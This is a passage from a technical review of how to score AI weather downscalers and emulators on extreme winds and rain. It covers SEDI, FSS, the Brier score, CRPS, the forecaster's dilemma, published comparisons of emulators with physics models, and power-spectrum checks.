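SEDI is also unaffected by the number of events in the sample if H and F stay the same. In an artificial example by Ferro and Stephenson, 100 events occur in 1,000 forecasts and then 300 in another 1,000, with H = 0.55 and F = 0.05 both times. SEDI stays at 0.71, but CSI rises from 0.38 to 0.49. A downscaler could therefore have a better CSI in a stormy year than in a quiet one without having improved. EDI, a simpler version of SEDI that leaves out the factors 1 − H and 1 − F, showed a similar advantage for 10-metre wind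 at Croatia's weather service. Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026), in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, found that it was consistent for both rare and frequent winds, while several common scores depended strongly on how often the event occurred.

SEDI is undefined if any cell of the table is zero, which can easily happen at the highest thresholds. It is also uncertain when events are few. Ferro and Stephenson's formula gives the sharper model's SEDI of 0.76 a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.07 if the 100 events are independent. If the events come from a few storms and are equivalent to only ten independent events, the interval is about ±0.22.

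Some papers use the name "SEDI" for a different score. *Retrieval-Augmented Foundation Models for Water Level Prediction in the Everglades* (2025) and *Uncovering Insights of Compound Flooding with Data-Driven AI* (2025) both define it as the share of observed extremes, high and low, for which the prediction is extreme in the same direction. False alarms do not lower this score. For strong winds alone, it equals the POD, so the sharper model would get 0.45 instead of 0.76. SEDI values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

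### Over-forecasting and matched percentiles

A model can often raise its CSI by forecasting too many events, because extra forecast events increase CSI whenever the share of them that are hits is above CSI / (1 + CSI). For the smoothing model that limit is about 15 per cent, so its CSI would rise even if five out of six extra forecasts were wrong.

Baldwin and Kain found that overforecasting raises CSI and ETS most when the event is rare and the forecast is misplaced. When the event covered about 3 per cent of the domain, both scores were highest at a frequency bias above 1 for any displacement, and the best bias grew with the displacement. If the forecast and observed areas are equal circles with centres one radius apart, doubling the forecast area raises POD from 0.39 to 0.68 and CSI from 0.24 to 0.29, because the larger circle covers more of the event even though its location is no better.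 For an event covering half the domain, ETS was highest at a bias below 1.

Smoothing benefits from this in the ten-cell example. At a threshold of 12 m/s, S's plateau covers both cells of the true band and six others, so its CSI is 2/8, or 0.25. D has the right number of events but puts both in the wrong cells, so its CSI is 0. A tester who looked only at moderate winds would prefer S, although it cannot produce a wind above 15 m/s.

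Over-forecasting can raise SEDI even when it lowers CSI. Suppose that a general increase in wind speed gives the sharper model another 100 forecast events, of which 15 are hits. Its frequency bias doubles to 2.0 and its CSI falls from 0.29 to 0.25, but its SEDI rises from 0.76 to 0.82. SEDI rises because the extra events are near the real ones, so some of them are hits. Events added at random would not raise it, because hardly any would be hits.

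Ferro and Stephenson therefore recommend calculating SEDI only after matching percentiles and reporting the frequency bias separately. If the reference exceeds 25 m/s in 1 per cent of cases, the tester sets the model's threshold at the speed the model exceeds in 1 per cent of cases. Both then have the same number of events, so the score depends only on whether the model's strongest winds coincide with the reference's.

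Suppose the smoothing model forecasts winds above 25 m/s only 30 times but above 19 m/s 100 times. If lowering its threshold to 19 m/s gave it 45 hits, its CSI would be 0.29, the same as the sharper model's. It would then be placing strong winds equally well and only making them too weak, which quantile mapping could correct. If it had only 30 hits at the lower threshold, its CSI would be 0.18, about what it was before. It would then also be placing strong winds less accurately than the sharper model, and no correction based on speed alone would improve the placement.

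Percentile matching is designed to ignore whether a model's winds are too weak, so it cannot replace a test that applies the same fixed speed to both datasets. A tester needs the fixed-speed scores, the frequency bias and the matched scores together. Matching can also fail on a very smooth field. The truth has two strong-wind cells, but S has eight cells tied at 15 m/s, so no threshold selects exactly two.

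### Near misses and the fractions skill score

At 25 m/s, S and D both have a CSI of 0. S forecasts no events, while D has two misses and two false alarms, which is the double penalty applied to yes-or-no events. Scored cell by cell, a forecast with no strong wind therefore does as badly as one that places the strong band two cells from where it occurred.

The fractions skill score (FSS) gives credit for near misses by comparing how much of each neighbourhood has strong wind. Roberts (2008), in *Assessing the spatial and temporal variation in the skill of precipitation forecasts*, describes the calculation for rain. The tester marks every cell above the threshold in both fields. Around each cell j, the tester then draws a window of a chosen size and calculates the fraction of marked cells in it, Mⱼ for the model and Oⱼ for the reference. The score is

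FSS = 1 − Σ(Mⱼ − Oⱼ)² / (ΣMⱼ² + ΣOⱼ²)

The fractions skill score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical fractions. With a five-cell window, and with cells outside the row counted as having no event, the ten-cell row gives these fractions at 25 m/s.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
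| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For D, the squared differences add up to 0.48 and the squares in each of the two rows add up to 0.72, so FSS is 1 − 0.48/1.44 = 0.67. For S, the numerator and denominator are both 0.72, so FSS is 0. At 12 m/s, S had the higher CSI but has the lower FSS, 0.52 compared with 0.67 for D, whose FSS is the same at both thresholds.

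FSS depends on the window size, so testers calculate it for several sizes. Forecast D scores 0 with a one-cell window, 0.40 with three cells, 0.67 with five and 0.77 with seven. Roberts treats a forecast as useful once its FSS is halfway between a random forecast's score and a perfect score of 1. A random forecast's FSS is about equal to the event's frequency, which is 0.2 in the ten-cell row, so the useful level is 0.6. In idealised tests, a forecast reaches that level when the window is about twice as wide as the typical displacement. D is displaced by two cells, and its FSS passes 0.6 between a three-cell and a five-cell window.

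The width at which a forecast becomes useful is easier to interpret than the score itself. Roberts calculated it for a year of rain forecasts from a 12 km Met Office model. For the wettest quarter of the area, the width was 30 km in the first hour and 65 km in the 24th. For the wettest 1 per cent, it was 140 km and 230 km. A forecast can therefore be useful for an ordinary rain area but far too imprecise for the heaviest rain. ECMWF is testing FSS as it moves to finer grids, partly because the score allows a natural comparison between forecasts at different resolutions.

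Forecast winds that are too weak also lower FSS. As the window grows to cover the whole domain, only the number of events matters and FSS approaches 2B/(1 + B²), where B is the frequency bias. The smoothing model has B = 0.30, which gives a limit of 0.55. Roberts therefore used matched percentiles, which make B equal to 1 and leave only placement errors.

*Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) gives another reason to match percentiles, proving that FSS can be higher for a model that forecasts too many events. For example, if the model's and the reference's fractions both have a standard deviation equal to the reference's mean and their correlation is 0.5, FSS is highest when the model forecasts 30 per cent more events than the reference. The gain is small in that case, from 0.75 to 0.77, but with no correlation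 FSS can rise from 0.50 to 0.58. Matching percentiles removes this advantage.

FSS doesn't remove the double penalty completely either. With the same values and a correlation of 0.5, FSS is highest when the model's fractions vary 65 per cent as much as the reference's, whereas squared error is lowest at 50 per cent. FSS therefore still favours some smoothing, but less than squared error does. The two percentages differ most for small windows and poorly correlated forecasts, which are typical of extreme winds.

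### Twenty Atlantic storms

*Kilometer-Scale AI Downscaling of Atlantic Hurricanes with Generative Ensembles*, by researchers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) and Emory University, uses SEDI, ETS and FSS together in a test on 20 named storms from 2020 to 2024, spanning Categories 1 to 5. The test covers the Gulf and the south-eastern United States on an 8 km grid.

The reference is CONUS404, a 40-year physics simulation at 4 km that the team averaged to 8 km. An emulator trained on data from 1980–2018 steps the regional atmosphere forward one hour at a time, and ERA5 fields every three hours keep it close to the real large-scale weather. A diffusion model then converts each hourly field into 20 members, restoring fine detail and adding rain, which the emulator does not predict. The system runs through a whole hurricane season without a restart. The team also ran it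 with GDAS/FNL, an analysis from the US weather service that was not in its training data.

The baseline is a regression network, based on a 2020 design, that refines each hourly ERA5 field separately. The wind and rain scores cover only times when at least one tropical cyclone was in the domain, so quiet weather did not dilute the results. Each ensemble member was scored individually. The fractions skill score (FSS) used windows of 9 × 9 cells, or 72 km across.

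For rain, the generative system had better SEDI, ETS and FSS than the regression baseline at every threshold. Its SEDI stayed high as the threshold rose, while the baseline's fell quickly. The baseline's FSS was close to zero beyond 10 mm an hour, so it put almost no heavy rain within a 72 km window of the right place. The generative system's ETS peaked at 5 mm an hour and declined slightly above that. The generative system scored nearly the same with GDAS/FNL as with ERA5.

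For 10-metre wind, the generative system driven by ERA5 and the regression baseline had comparable scores at thresholds up to 20 m/s. The study attributes this to strong surface winds following the large-scale circulation more directly than heavy rain does, so ERA5 already contains much of the information. The generative system was ahead only at 25 and 30 m/s. At these speeds, more of the wind is in narrow features that the coarse input lacks, so a regression model should be weakest there.

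When driven by GDAS/FNL, the generative system had worse wind scores between 15 and 30 m/s than either model driven by ERA5, including the regression baseline. The study attributes this to differences in wind quality between the two analyses. For winds up to 20 m/s, changing the input therefore made more difference than changing the type of model.

It is unclear how much of the lead at 25 and 30 m/s comes from the diffusion model, because the baseline also lacks the hourly emulator and has a different architecture. The threshold scores are reported without frequency bias or matched percentiles, so a reader cannot tell whether the baseline misplaced its strongest winds or just made them too weak. Winds above 30 m/s probably come from only the strongest few of the 20 storms, so the scores there are the least certain.

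Using CONUS404 as the reference may have lowered every model's scores. CONUS404 follows the observed weather only loosely inside its domain, and several of its storms, including Sally, Eta and Elsa, drifted further from their observed tracks than the ERA5-driven versions did. A model that placed such a storm correctly would get misses and false alarms against CONUS404. The 72 km window of FSS absorbs some of this displacement, but SEDI and ETS do not. The comparison between the generative system and the baseline is still reasonably fair because both take their storm positions from ERA5.

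The ensemble's probabilities beat a constant forecast equal to the event's average frequency at every threshold, but they were not well calibrated. The reliability curves, which compare forecast probabilities with how often the reference exceeded the threshold, tended to lie above the diagonal, meaning that these events were generally more frequent than forecast. This suggests that the members still had too few extreme events, a frequency bias below 1. According to the study, the ensemble's spread comes only from the diffusion model, so it does not include uncertainty about the large-scale weather.

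With ERA5 as input, the generative system beat the regression baseline in all 20 storms when compared with best-track peak winds. This comparison does not depend on CONUS404's storm positions, and it agrees with the scores at 25 and 30 m/s. CONUS404 itself had the smallest peak-wind errors in every storm except Eta.

Lee (2026) found a less consistent benefit for wind. *Development and Evaluation of a 1.5 km CorrDiff Downscaling System* compares CorrDiff, trained to refine ERA5 over the Korean Peninsula, with its own regression stage. For 10-metre wind, CorrDiff had a smaller bias and more realistic variability than the regression stage, but a higher RMSE and a lower correlation with the reference. It improved most consistently on heat, with a higher POD and CSI than the regression stage for temperatures above the reference's 99th percentile.

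## Scoring probabilities of strong wind

The threshold scores above are computed on one field at a time, where each cell is either above 25 m/s or below it. An ensemble also gives probabilities. If 12 of 16 members exceed 25 m/s in a cell, the forecast chance of strong wind there is 75 per cent. A warning service can weigh that chance against the harm of a false alarm. Probability scores measure how good these probabilities are. They suit generative downscalers well, provided that the tester scores the ensemble as a whole and includes the calm days.

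### The Brier score and the reliability diagram

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability. For each cell and hour, let p be the forecast probability of wind above the threshold, usually the share of members that exceed it. Let o be 1 if the reference exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. Over N cases the score is

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0. In the ten-cell example, with a threshold of 25 m/s, ensemble E gives a probability of 0.25 in cells 2 to 9 and zero in the two end cells. Its squared error is 0.5625 in each of the two cells that contain the band and 0.0625 in each of six others, so its Brier score is 0.15. The smooth forecast S never reaches 25 m/s, so it gives a probability of zero everywhere, is wrong in two cells and scores 0.20. The sharp but misplaced forecast D gives a probability of 0 or 1 in every cell and is wrong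 in four, so it scores 0.40.

A reliability diagram shows whether strong wind happens as often as forecast. The tester groups the cases by forecast probability and plots how often strong wind occurred in each group against that probability. If strong wind followed 30 per cent of the forecasts that gave it a 30 per cent chance, the point for that group lies on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean that strong wind was more common than forecast, as in the NCAR hurricane ensemble. E is reliable, because it gave eight cells a 25 per cent chance and two of them had the band. S has a single point, with a forecast probability of zero and an observed frequency of 20 per cent.

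A useless forecast can be reliable too. Giving all ten cells a 20 per cent chance puts the point exactly on the diagonal but tells nobody where the band is, and the Brier score of 0.16 is almost as good as E's. The score splits into parts that separate the two qualities:

BS = reliability error − resolution + ō(1 − ō)

Here ō is the overall frequency of the event, 0.2 in the example. The reliability error is the mean squared distance of the points from the diagonal. Resolution is the mean squared difference between each group's observed frequency and ō, so it is larger when the forecasts separate likely cells from unlikely ones. The sum is 0 − 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.15 for E and 0.04 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.20 for S. Most of the gap comes from S's wrong probabilities, which a statistical correction can repair.

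### The continuous ranked probability score and its tail

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, so the tester does not have to choose one. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the wind is at or below z, and y is the reference wind, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The result is in metres per second. For an ensemble of M members it equals

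(1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the members' average distance from the reference. The second lowers the score according to how far apart the members are. With only one member, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error.

Ordinary winds dominate the CRPS because they are so common. The threshold-weighted CRPS keeps only the part of the integral above a chosen speed t:

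twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

To compute it, the tester raises every value below t to t, in both the members and the reference, then applies the ordinary formula. The table gives all three scores for the ten-cell example, with t at 25 m/s. The table also includes a forecast of 10 m/s everywhere and the average result for one member of E drawn at random.

| Forecast | Brier score | CRPS (m/s) | Threshold-weighted CRPS (m/s) |
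|---|---|---|---|
| E, all four members | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| S | 0.20 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.40 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| One random member of E | 0.30 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 m/s everywhere | 0.20 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

S and the forecast of 10 m/s everywhere have identical tail scores because neither reaches 25 m/s. A tester who used only this threshold could not distinguish a smoothed storm from no storm. At 12 m/s, S has a Brier score of 0.60 and the uniform forecast has 0.20, so it helps to plot the score over a range of thresholds.

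Threshold weighting does not remove the double penalty. D's band has the right strength and width, yet D's threshold-weighted CRPS is twice that of S. The band's unlucky position explains only part of this, since a random member of E, which is a draw from the true distribution, scores 1.5 on average, still worse than S. As with squared error, a single draw from a perfect generative model has twice the expected score of the full distribution.

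Testers should therefore compute these scores from the whole ensemble. If they score each member separately and average the results, a perfect generative downscaler can score worse than a model that never forecasts strong wind. The wind-speed distribution, FSS and power spectrum are better tests of wind strength for a model that gives only one field.

Small ensembles have a milder version of the same problem. If the true chance of strong wind is p, an ensemble of M random members from a perfect model has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p)(1 + 1/M). Always forecasting a probability of zero gives an expected score of p. The perfect ensemble is better only if p exceeds 1/(M + 1), which is 11 per cent for eight members and 2 per cent for 50. In most cells, the chance of an extreme wind is lower than that. The "fair" Brier score corrects for ensemble size by subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(M − 1) from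 each case's score, where p̂ is the share of members above the threshold. The fair CRPS replaces M² in the second term with M(M − 1). Both fair scores need at least two members.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the storms can reward a forecast that predicts strong wind everywhere. In the ten-cell row, this leaves only cells 4 and 5, so a forecast of 30 m/s in all ten cells would get a perfect score.

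*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show how badly this can go. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ and unpredictable noise that supplies two thirds of the variance, and the outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulation compares three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution around it. The second always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. The third, the "extremist", shifts the perfect forecast upwards by 2.5. The table gives their average scores over 10,000 cases and over only those in which the outcome exceeded 1.64, about the top 5 per cent.

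| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst CRPS over all cases but the best over the extremes, because selecting only the extremes removes all the days with its false alarms. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the true distribution. Multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y has the same effect as the selection, because the best forecast then has a density proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of the true density g(y). If the weight is 1 for extremes and 0 otherwise, the best strategy is to put all the probability above the threshold every day.

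The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this because its weight applies to the thresholds z, which the tester fixes in advance. Calm days stay in the average, and any probability a forecast places above t on such a day worsens its score. But its scores for the perfect forecaster and the long-run distribution differed by only 0.001. In further simulations, significance tests based on weighted scores generally detected the better forecast no more often than tests based on unweighted scores. Tail scores are therefore worth reporting in addition to the ordinary CRPS.

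Selecting cases by outcome makes even a perfect forecast look too weak, as with HiROv2's cyclone peaks. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster's mean is on average 1.33 too low for outcomes of 2 and 2 too low for outcomes of 3, so the shortfall grows linearly with the size of the event. The effect shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable, so selection should distort tests of winds determined by terrain less than tests of thunderstorm or eyewall winds.

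### The dispute over record-breaking wind

The main case in which this matters is now a test of global forecast emulators on record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which are all deterministic, meaning that they give one forecast for each starting state. For each calendar month and each land cell outside Antarctica, the team took the highest ERA5 wind from 1979 to 2017 as the record. ERA5 winds exceeded these records in 53,345 cases in 2020. The team computed the RMSE over those cases alone and compared the emulators with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast.

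Over all cases in 2020, the three emulators had lower errors than HRES for 10-metre wind at nearly every lead time. Over the record cases, HRES had lower errors at almost all lead times, and the gap was widest in the first days. The emulators' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the emulators are structurally unable to extrapolate, with a soft cap on their forecasts near the highest values in the training data.

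They knew of the forecaster's dilemma and ran checks that do not rest on observed records alone. One check used only cases in which HRES and an operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, and HRES still had the lower error. Another raised or lowered each model's forecasts by multiples of their standard deviation and plotted precision (one minus the false alarm ratio) against recall (the probability of detection). HRES had higher precision at the same recall. This second check is their best evidence because it counts false alarms and because the shifts can compensate for forecasts that are merely too weak.

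The precision test is not quite even for wind, though. The emulators were scored against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, which had 338,235 wind records by the same definition, over six times as many as ERA5. High precision is easier to reach when events are common. The counts for heat were nearly equal, so this objection does not apply there. The check on jointly forecast records is also incomplete because it leaves out the days on which HRES alone forecast a record and may have been wrong.

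Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, object to scoring only the record cases because this favours whichever model forecasts extremes more often. They compared the same emulators with HRES on all cases from 702 starting times in 2020, using ERA5 as the reference for every model. They first turned each single forecast into a probability distribution with a method called EasyUQ. At each grid point and lead time, EasyUQ uses the outcomes that followed each forecast value to fit the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, with the only constraint that a higher forecast may not lead to a lower distribution. They then computed the threshold-weighted CRPS.

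GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. For monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, including wind, at every lead time. Pangu-Weather had the best (lowest) scores for all-time wind records from the third day onwards. The argument for this design is that every model gets the best possible correction, so a model trained on squared error is not penalized for learning to forecast the mean.

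The lead is not large at individual places. For winds and other variables above the local 99th percentile, no model was significantly better than all the others in 93.5 per cent of combinations of place, variable and lead time. The correction was also fitted to the 2020 observations it was scored on. When Biegert and colleagues fitted it to 2018–2019 instead for Pangu-Weather and HRES, the ranking mostly held at the 99th percentile, but each model's score worsened by more than the difference between the two. The comparison failed for records because EasyUQ can only produce values that were in the data it was fitted to. It gave every new record a probability of zero, so the two models' scores were identical.

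### What recalibration hides

EasyUQ can be applied to S by treating the ten cells as ten dates at one place. Where S forecast 15 m/s, the true wind was 30 m/s in two of the eight cells. Where it forecast 10 m/s, the wind was always 10 m/s. The corrected forecast therefore gives a 25 per cent chance of 30 m/s in cells 2 to 9 and none at the ends. This is the same as ensemble E, with a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.75. D scores slightly worse, at 0.80. It forecast strong wind only where the wind was calm, and EasyUQ does not allow a higher forecast to give a lower chance of strong wind, so the method pools all ten cells into a 20 per cent chance everywhere.

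S would get the same score if its plateau were at 10.1 m/s instead of 15. At a fixed threshold, the score depends only on the order of the forecasts from weakest to strongest, and recalibration restores whatever amplitude the model has lost. The score measures how much information about extremes a forecast contains, but it cannot reveal smoothing, because halving every wind speed would leave a downscaler's score unchanged. Recalibration also does not return a usable fine-scale wind field, since it produces a separate distribution for each point without the spatial structure of a storm.

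The two teams were thus measuring different things. Biegert and colleagues summarise a companion study of records in 2022, in which the ranking of the same forecasts changed with the evaluation method. HRES beat the emulators when only observed records counted. After recalibration, it was best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. The emulators mostly missed records, while HRES mostly raised false alarms. The study attributes the changes in ranking mainly to miscalibration, not to differences in how well the models distinguish extreme days from ordinary ones.

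Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the test by Zhang and colleagues on a coarser grid and judged all models against a common reference. For temperature, the ranking reversed when they switched the reference from ERA5 to the ECMWF analysis. For wind, HRES had lower error than the emulators on observed records with either reference and at every lead time. But for wind records that both an emulator and HRES forecast, the emulators were closer to ERA5.

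There is therefore good evidence that the emulators' raw winds are too weak in record storms, which matters to anyone who reads the forecast speed directly. The claim that the emulators cannot extrapolate is not well supported, because an ideal mean forecast would show the same growing shortfall. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that on record heat, HRES, a single run of ECMWF's physics-based system, was warmer than the mean of the physics ensemble in more than 80 per cent of cases and had a much lower error. A failure to extrapolate cannot explain this difference, because both forecasts come from the same system. The ensemble mean tends to be cooler because averaging reduces the amplitude that a single run keeps.

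### Ensembles beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested emulators that produce ensembles and so don't need recalibration. They compared four with ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble over land in 2022, using the fair threshold-weighted CRPS over all dates. The threshold was the local monthly wind record for 1979–2021. For forecasts two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and Google's WeatherNext 2 had scores 16 to 19 per cent lower (better) than the physics ensemble. GenCast-mini, a small version of a diffusion model, was 29 per cent worse.

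The advantage faded for stronger winds and longer forecasts. Ten days ahead, at a threshold two local standard deviations above the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5 per cent worse than the physics ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. WeatherNext 2 also gave such winds a probability more than five times their observed frequency. Only 200 combinations of cell and time had winds that strong, many probably from the same storms.

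These results show how much the choice of cases matters, even for ensembles. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast scored better than the physics ensemble above the record, but their ordinary CRPS for wind was nearly 20 per cent worse. On the record cases alone, it was 27 to 31 per cent worse. A good tail score can come largely from avoiding false alarms. For heat records, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's gain at two days came from cases in which no record fell. A tester can check this by splitting the score into contributions from cases above and below the threshold, dividing both by the total number of cases so that they add up to the full score.

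### Neighbouring cells as an ensemble

A tester can get probabilities from a model that gives only one field by treating the grid cells around a station as ensemble members. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) combined this method with the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare six-hour rainfall from GraphCast, on a grid of about 25 km, with that from HRRR, a 3 km American physics model. It scored both against rain gauges across the contiguous United States over 32 months, using the local 99th percentile in ERA5 as the threshold.

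GraphCast had the better tail score at every lead time up to 48 hours when the models were compared point by point. When the team instead used a neighbourhood of 7 × 9 HRRR cells, which covers about the same area as one GraphCast cell, HRRR scored better at short lead times but not at longer ones. Comparing 21 × 27 HRRR cells with 3 × 3 GraphCast cells gave the same pattern. Enlarging the neighbourhood improved HRRR's tail score much more than GraphCast's, as expected if the double penalty had worsened the score of HRRR, the sharper model.

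The same step improves D's scores. With the five-cell window used earlier for FSS, D gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 in the two cells that contain the band. Its Brier score falls from 0.40 to 0.152 and its threshold-weighted CRPS from 2.0 to 0.76, almost level with E. S stays at 0.20 and 1.0 for any window width because none of its cells exceeds 25 m/s. A neighbourhood score can therefore reward a single sharp field while still penalising a smooth one for its missing peaks.

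This method does not fully penalise a model for forecasting extremes too rarely. Loveday and Hertneky found that GraphCast forecast heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it, yet its tail score was competitive from the second day. Part of this shortfall arises because GraphCast's values are 25 km averages. Averaging HRRR over 7 × 9 cells made its heavy rain less frequent, but by much less than GraphCast's shortfall, so smoothing probably explains most of the rest. The method is also weaker for wind in mountains, because the neighbours of a station on a ridge include the valley floor. Correcting each neighbour's values against the station record, as the team did in an additional test, only partly solves the problem.

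### Tropical cyclones in October 2026

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a model can have the best probability scores and still make its cyclones too weak. The study covers 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength, with forecasts of up to 15 days from ensembles of about 50 members. For the 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, it compares GenCast with NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, both emulators trained on ERA5. For the 53 storms from 2025, it compares an operational GenCast with FGN, the emulator behind WeatherNext 2. The ECMWF physics ensemble is the baseline in both comparisons.

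In the first group, GenCast's CRPS near the cyclones was 3 to 5 per cent lower than FourCastNet 3's for most of the forecast. To measure storm strength, the team found the highest wind in each member and averaged those peaks, so the averaging did not flatten the storms. GenCast's peaks were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, and FourCastNet 3 had a smaller bias up to about day six despite its worse CRPS. The CRPS combined seven variables over whole cyclone regions, so the few cells with the strongest wind had little effect on it.

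In 2025, FGN gave the observed storm position a higher probability than the physics ensemble did for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that could be scored. It also had the best Brier scores for the location of strong winds at nearly all lead times. That test used matched 90th percentiles, so uniformly weak winds could not lower the score. FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds relative to the ECMWF analysis at short and intermediate lead times. The physics ensemble's bias stayed within 10 per cent. Diagrams of where the observations fell within the ensembles also showed calibration errors in the emulators.

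The choice of storms may explain some of the weakness, because the study kept only those that became hurricanes. But the physics ensemble was tested on the same storms and had no comparable bias, which suggests a real difference between the models. The emulators' training data may be one cause. Both operational emulators were trained further on the ECMWF analysis, but their peak winds and central pressures remained closer to those of ERA5, whose cyclones are too weak.

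## Checking how much variance a model keeps at each scale

A pooled distribution can show that a model's strongest winds are too weak, but not which features the model has smoothed. The power spectrum helps identify them because it gives the variance at each wavelength. A downscaler gets the long waves from its input and has to generate the short ones itself, so smoothing reduces the variance at short wavelengths. This loss is hard to detect in the total variance because most of the variance in a wind field is at long wavelengths.

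### From a regional map to a curve

The usual tool is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a rectangular map as a sum of waves of different lengths and directions. It treats the map as if it repeated, with the eastern edge joined to the western one. If the wind is 5 m/s at one edge and 15 m/s at the other, the transform has to reproduce a 10 m/s jump where they meet, which takes waves of every length. The jump is nearly the same in the model and the reference, so it adds similar false power to both at short wavelengths and can make a smooth model seem to have detail that it lacks.

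To prevent this, the tester can subtract a straight-line trend from each row and column so that opposite edges match. A cosine transform also works, because it treats the map as if its mirror image followed it. The tester can also multiply the map by a window that falls smoothly to zero at the edges. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026), a study of kilometre-scale rain forecasts for Switzerland, subtracts the mean and then tapers the outer 5 per cent on each side. The model output and the reference need the same treatment.

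For a map of H × W points, let F(m, n) be the transform's coefficient for the wave that fits m times into the height and n times into the width. Its power and wavelength are

P(m, n) = |F(m, n)|² / (HW)² and L = 1 / √[ (m/HΔ)² + (n/WΔ)² ]

where Δ is the grid spacing. Apart from the m = n = 0 term, which is the square of the mean, the powers add up to the variance of the map. The tester groups waves of similar length, whatever their direction, and adds up the power in each group. Some studies average within each group instead. That changes the slope of the curve, because there are more short waves than long ones, but it leaves the ratio of model to reference unchanged. On the 448 × 448 grid that CorrDiff uses for Taiwan, the wavelengths along the grid run from 4 km, or two cells, to 896 km.

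The spectrum of a single map is noisy, so testers average over many cases. *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning* (2024) averages the logarithms of the spectra, which gives every day equal weight. This can hide a failure in storms. Suppose the short waves have a power of 100 on one stormy day and 1 on each of nine calm days, and a model halves that power only in the storm. The ratio of the model's average power to the true average is 0.54, while averaging logarithms gives 0.93. For extreme winds, averaging the power itself is better, as is computing a separate spectrum for stormy days picked from the coarse input.

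The last step is to plot the model's power divided by the reference's at each wavelength. A ratio of 1 means the model has the right variance. A lower ratio indicates smoothing, and a higher one indicates noise. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), which presents a global forecast model, computes the ratio for each of 20 ensemble members and then averages the ratios. Averaging the fields first would remove variance that the individual members have, because their details differ and cancel. At wavelengths where the input determines nothing, the mean of 16 members from a perfect generative model has only a sixteenth of the true power.

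### The ten-cell row as a sum of waves

The row in the ten-cell example has the same wind at both ends, so it has no trend to remove. The table gives the variance at each wavelength. The shortest possible wave, two cells long, contributes no variance in any of these rows.

| Wavelength (cells) | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 28.9 | 20.9 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 64 |
| D (sharp, misplaced) | 28.9 | 20.9 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 64 |
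| S (smooth) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 4 |

S has a sixteenth of the true power at every wavelength, so the ratio reveals the loss. For D the ratio is 1 at every wavelength, because D is the truth shifted by two cells. Shifting a wave moves its crests without changing their height, and power depends only on the height.

S's spectrum has exactly the right shape, so a tester also has to check its level. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a set of physical tests for global emulators, includes a comparison that first divides each spectrum by its total. S would pass this comparison perfectly but fail the companion measure, which uses the unscaled spectrum. Real smoothing usually reduces variance most at short wavelengths, but here it reduces variance by the same proportion at every wavelength because the band could be almost anywhere in the row.

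The spectrum can also reveal errors that a histogram misses. If the two cells of strong wind are at 2 and 7 instead of side by side, the distribution of speeds is still exact, but the power at the four wavelengths becomes 0, 32, 0 and 32. A model that scatters strong winds as isolated cells therefore fails the spectral test even though it passes the tail test.

### Spectra of global fields

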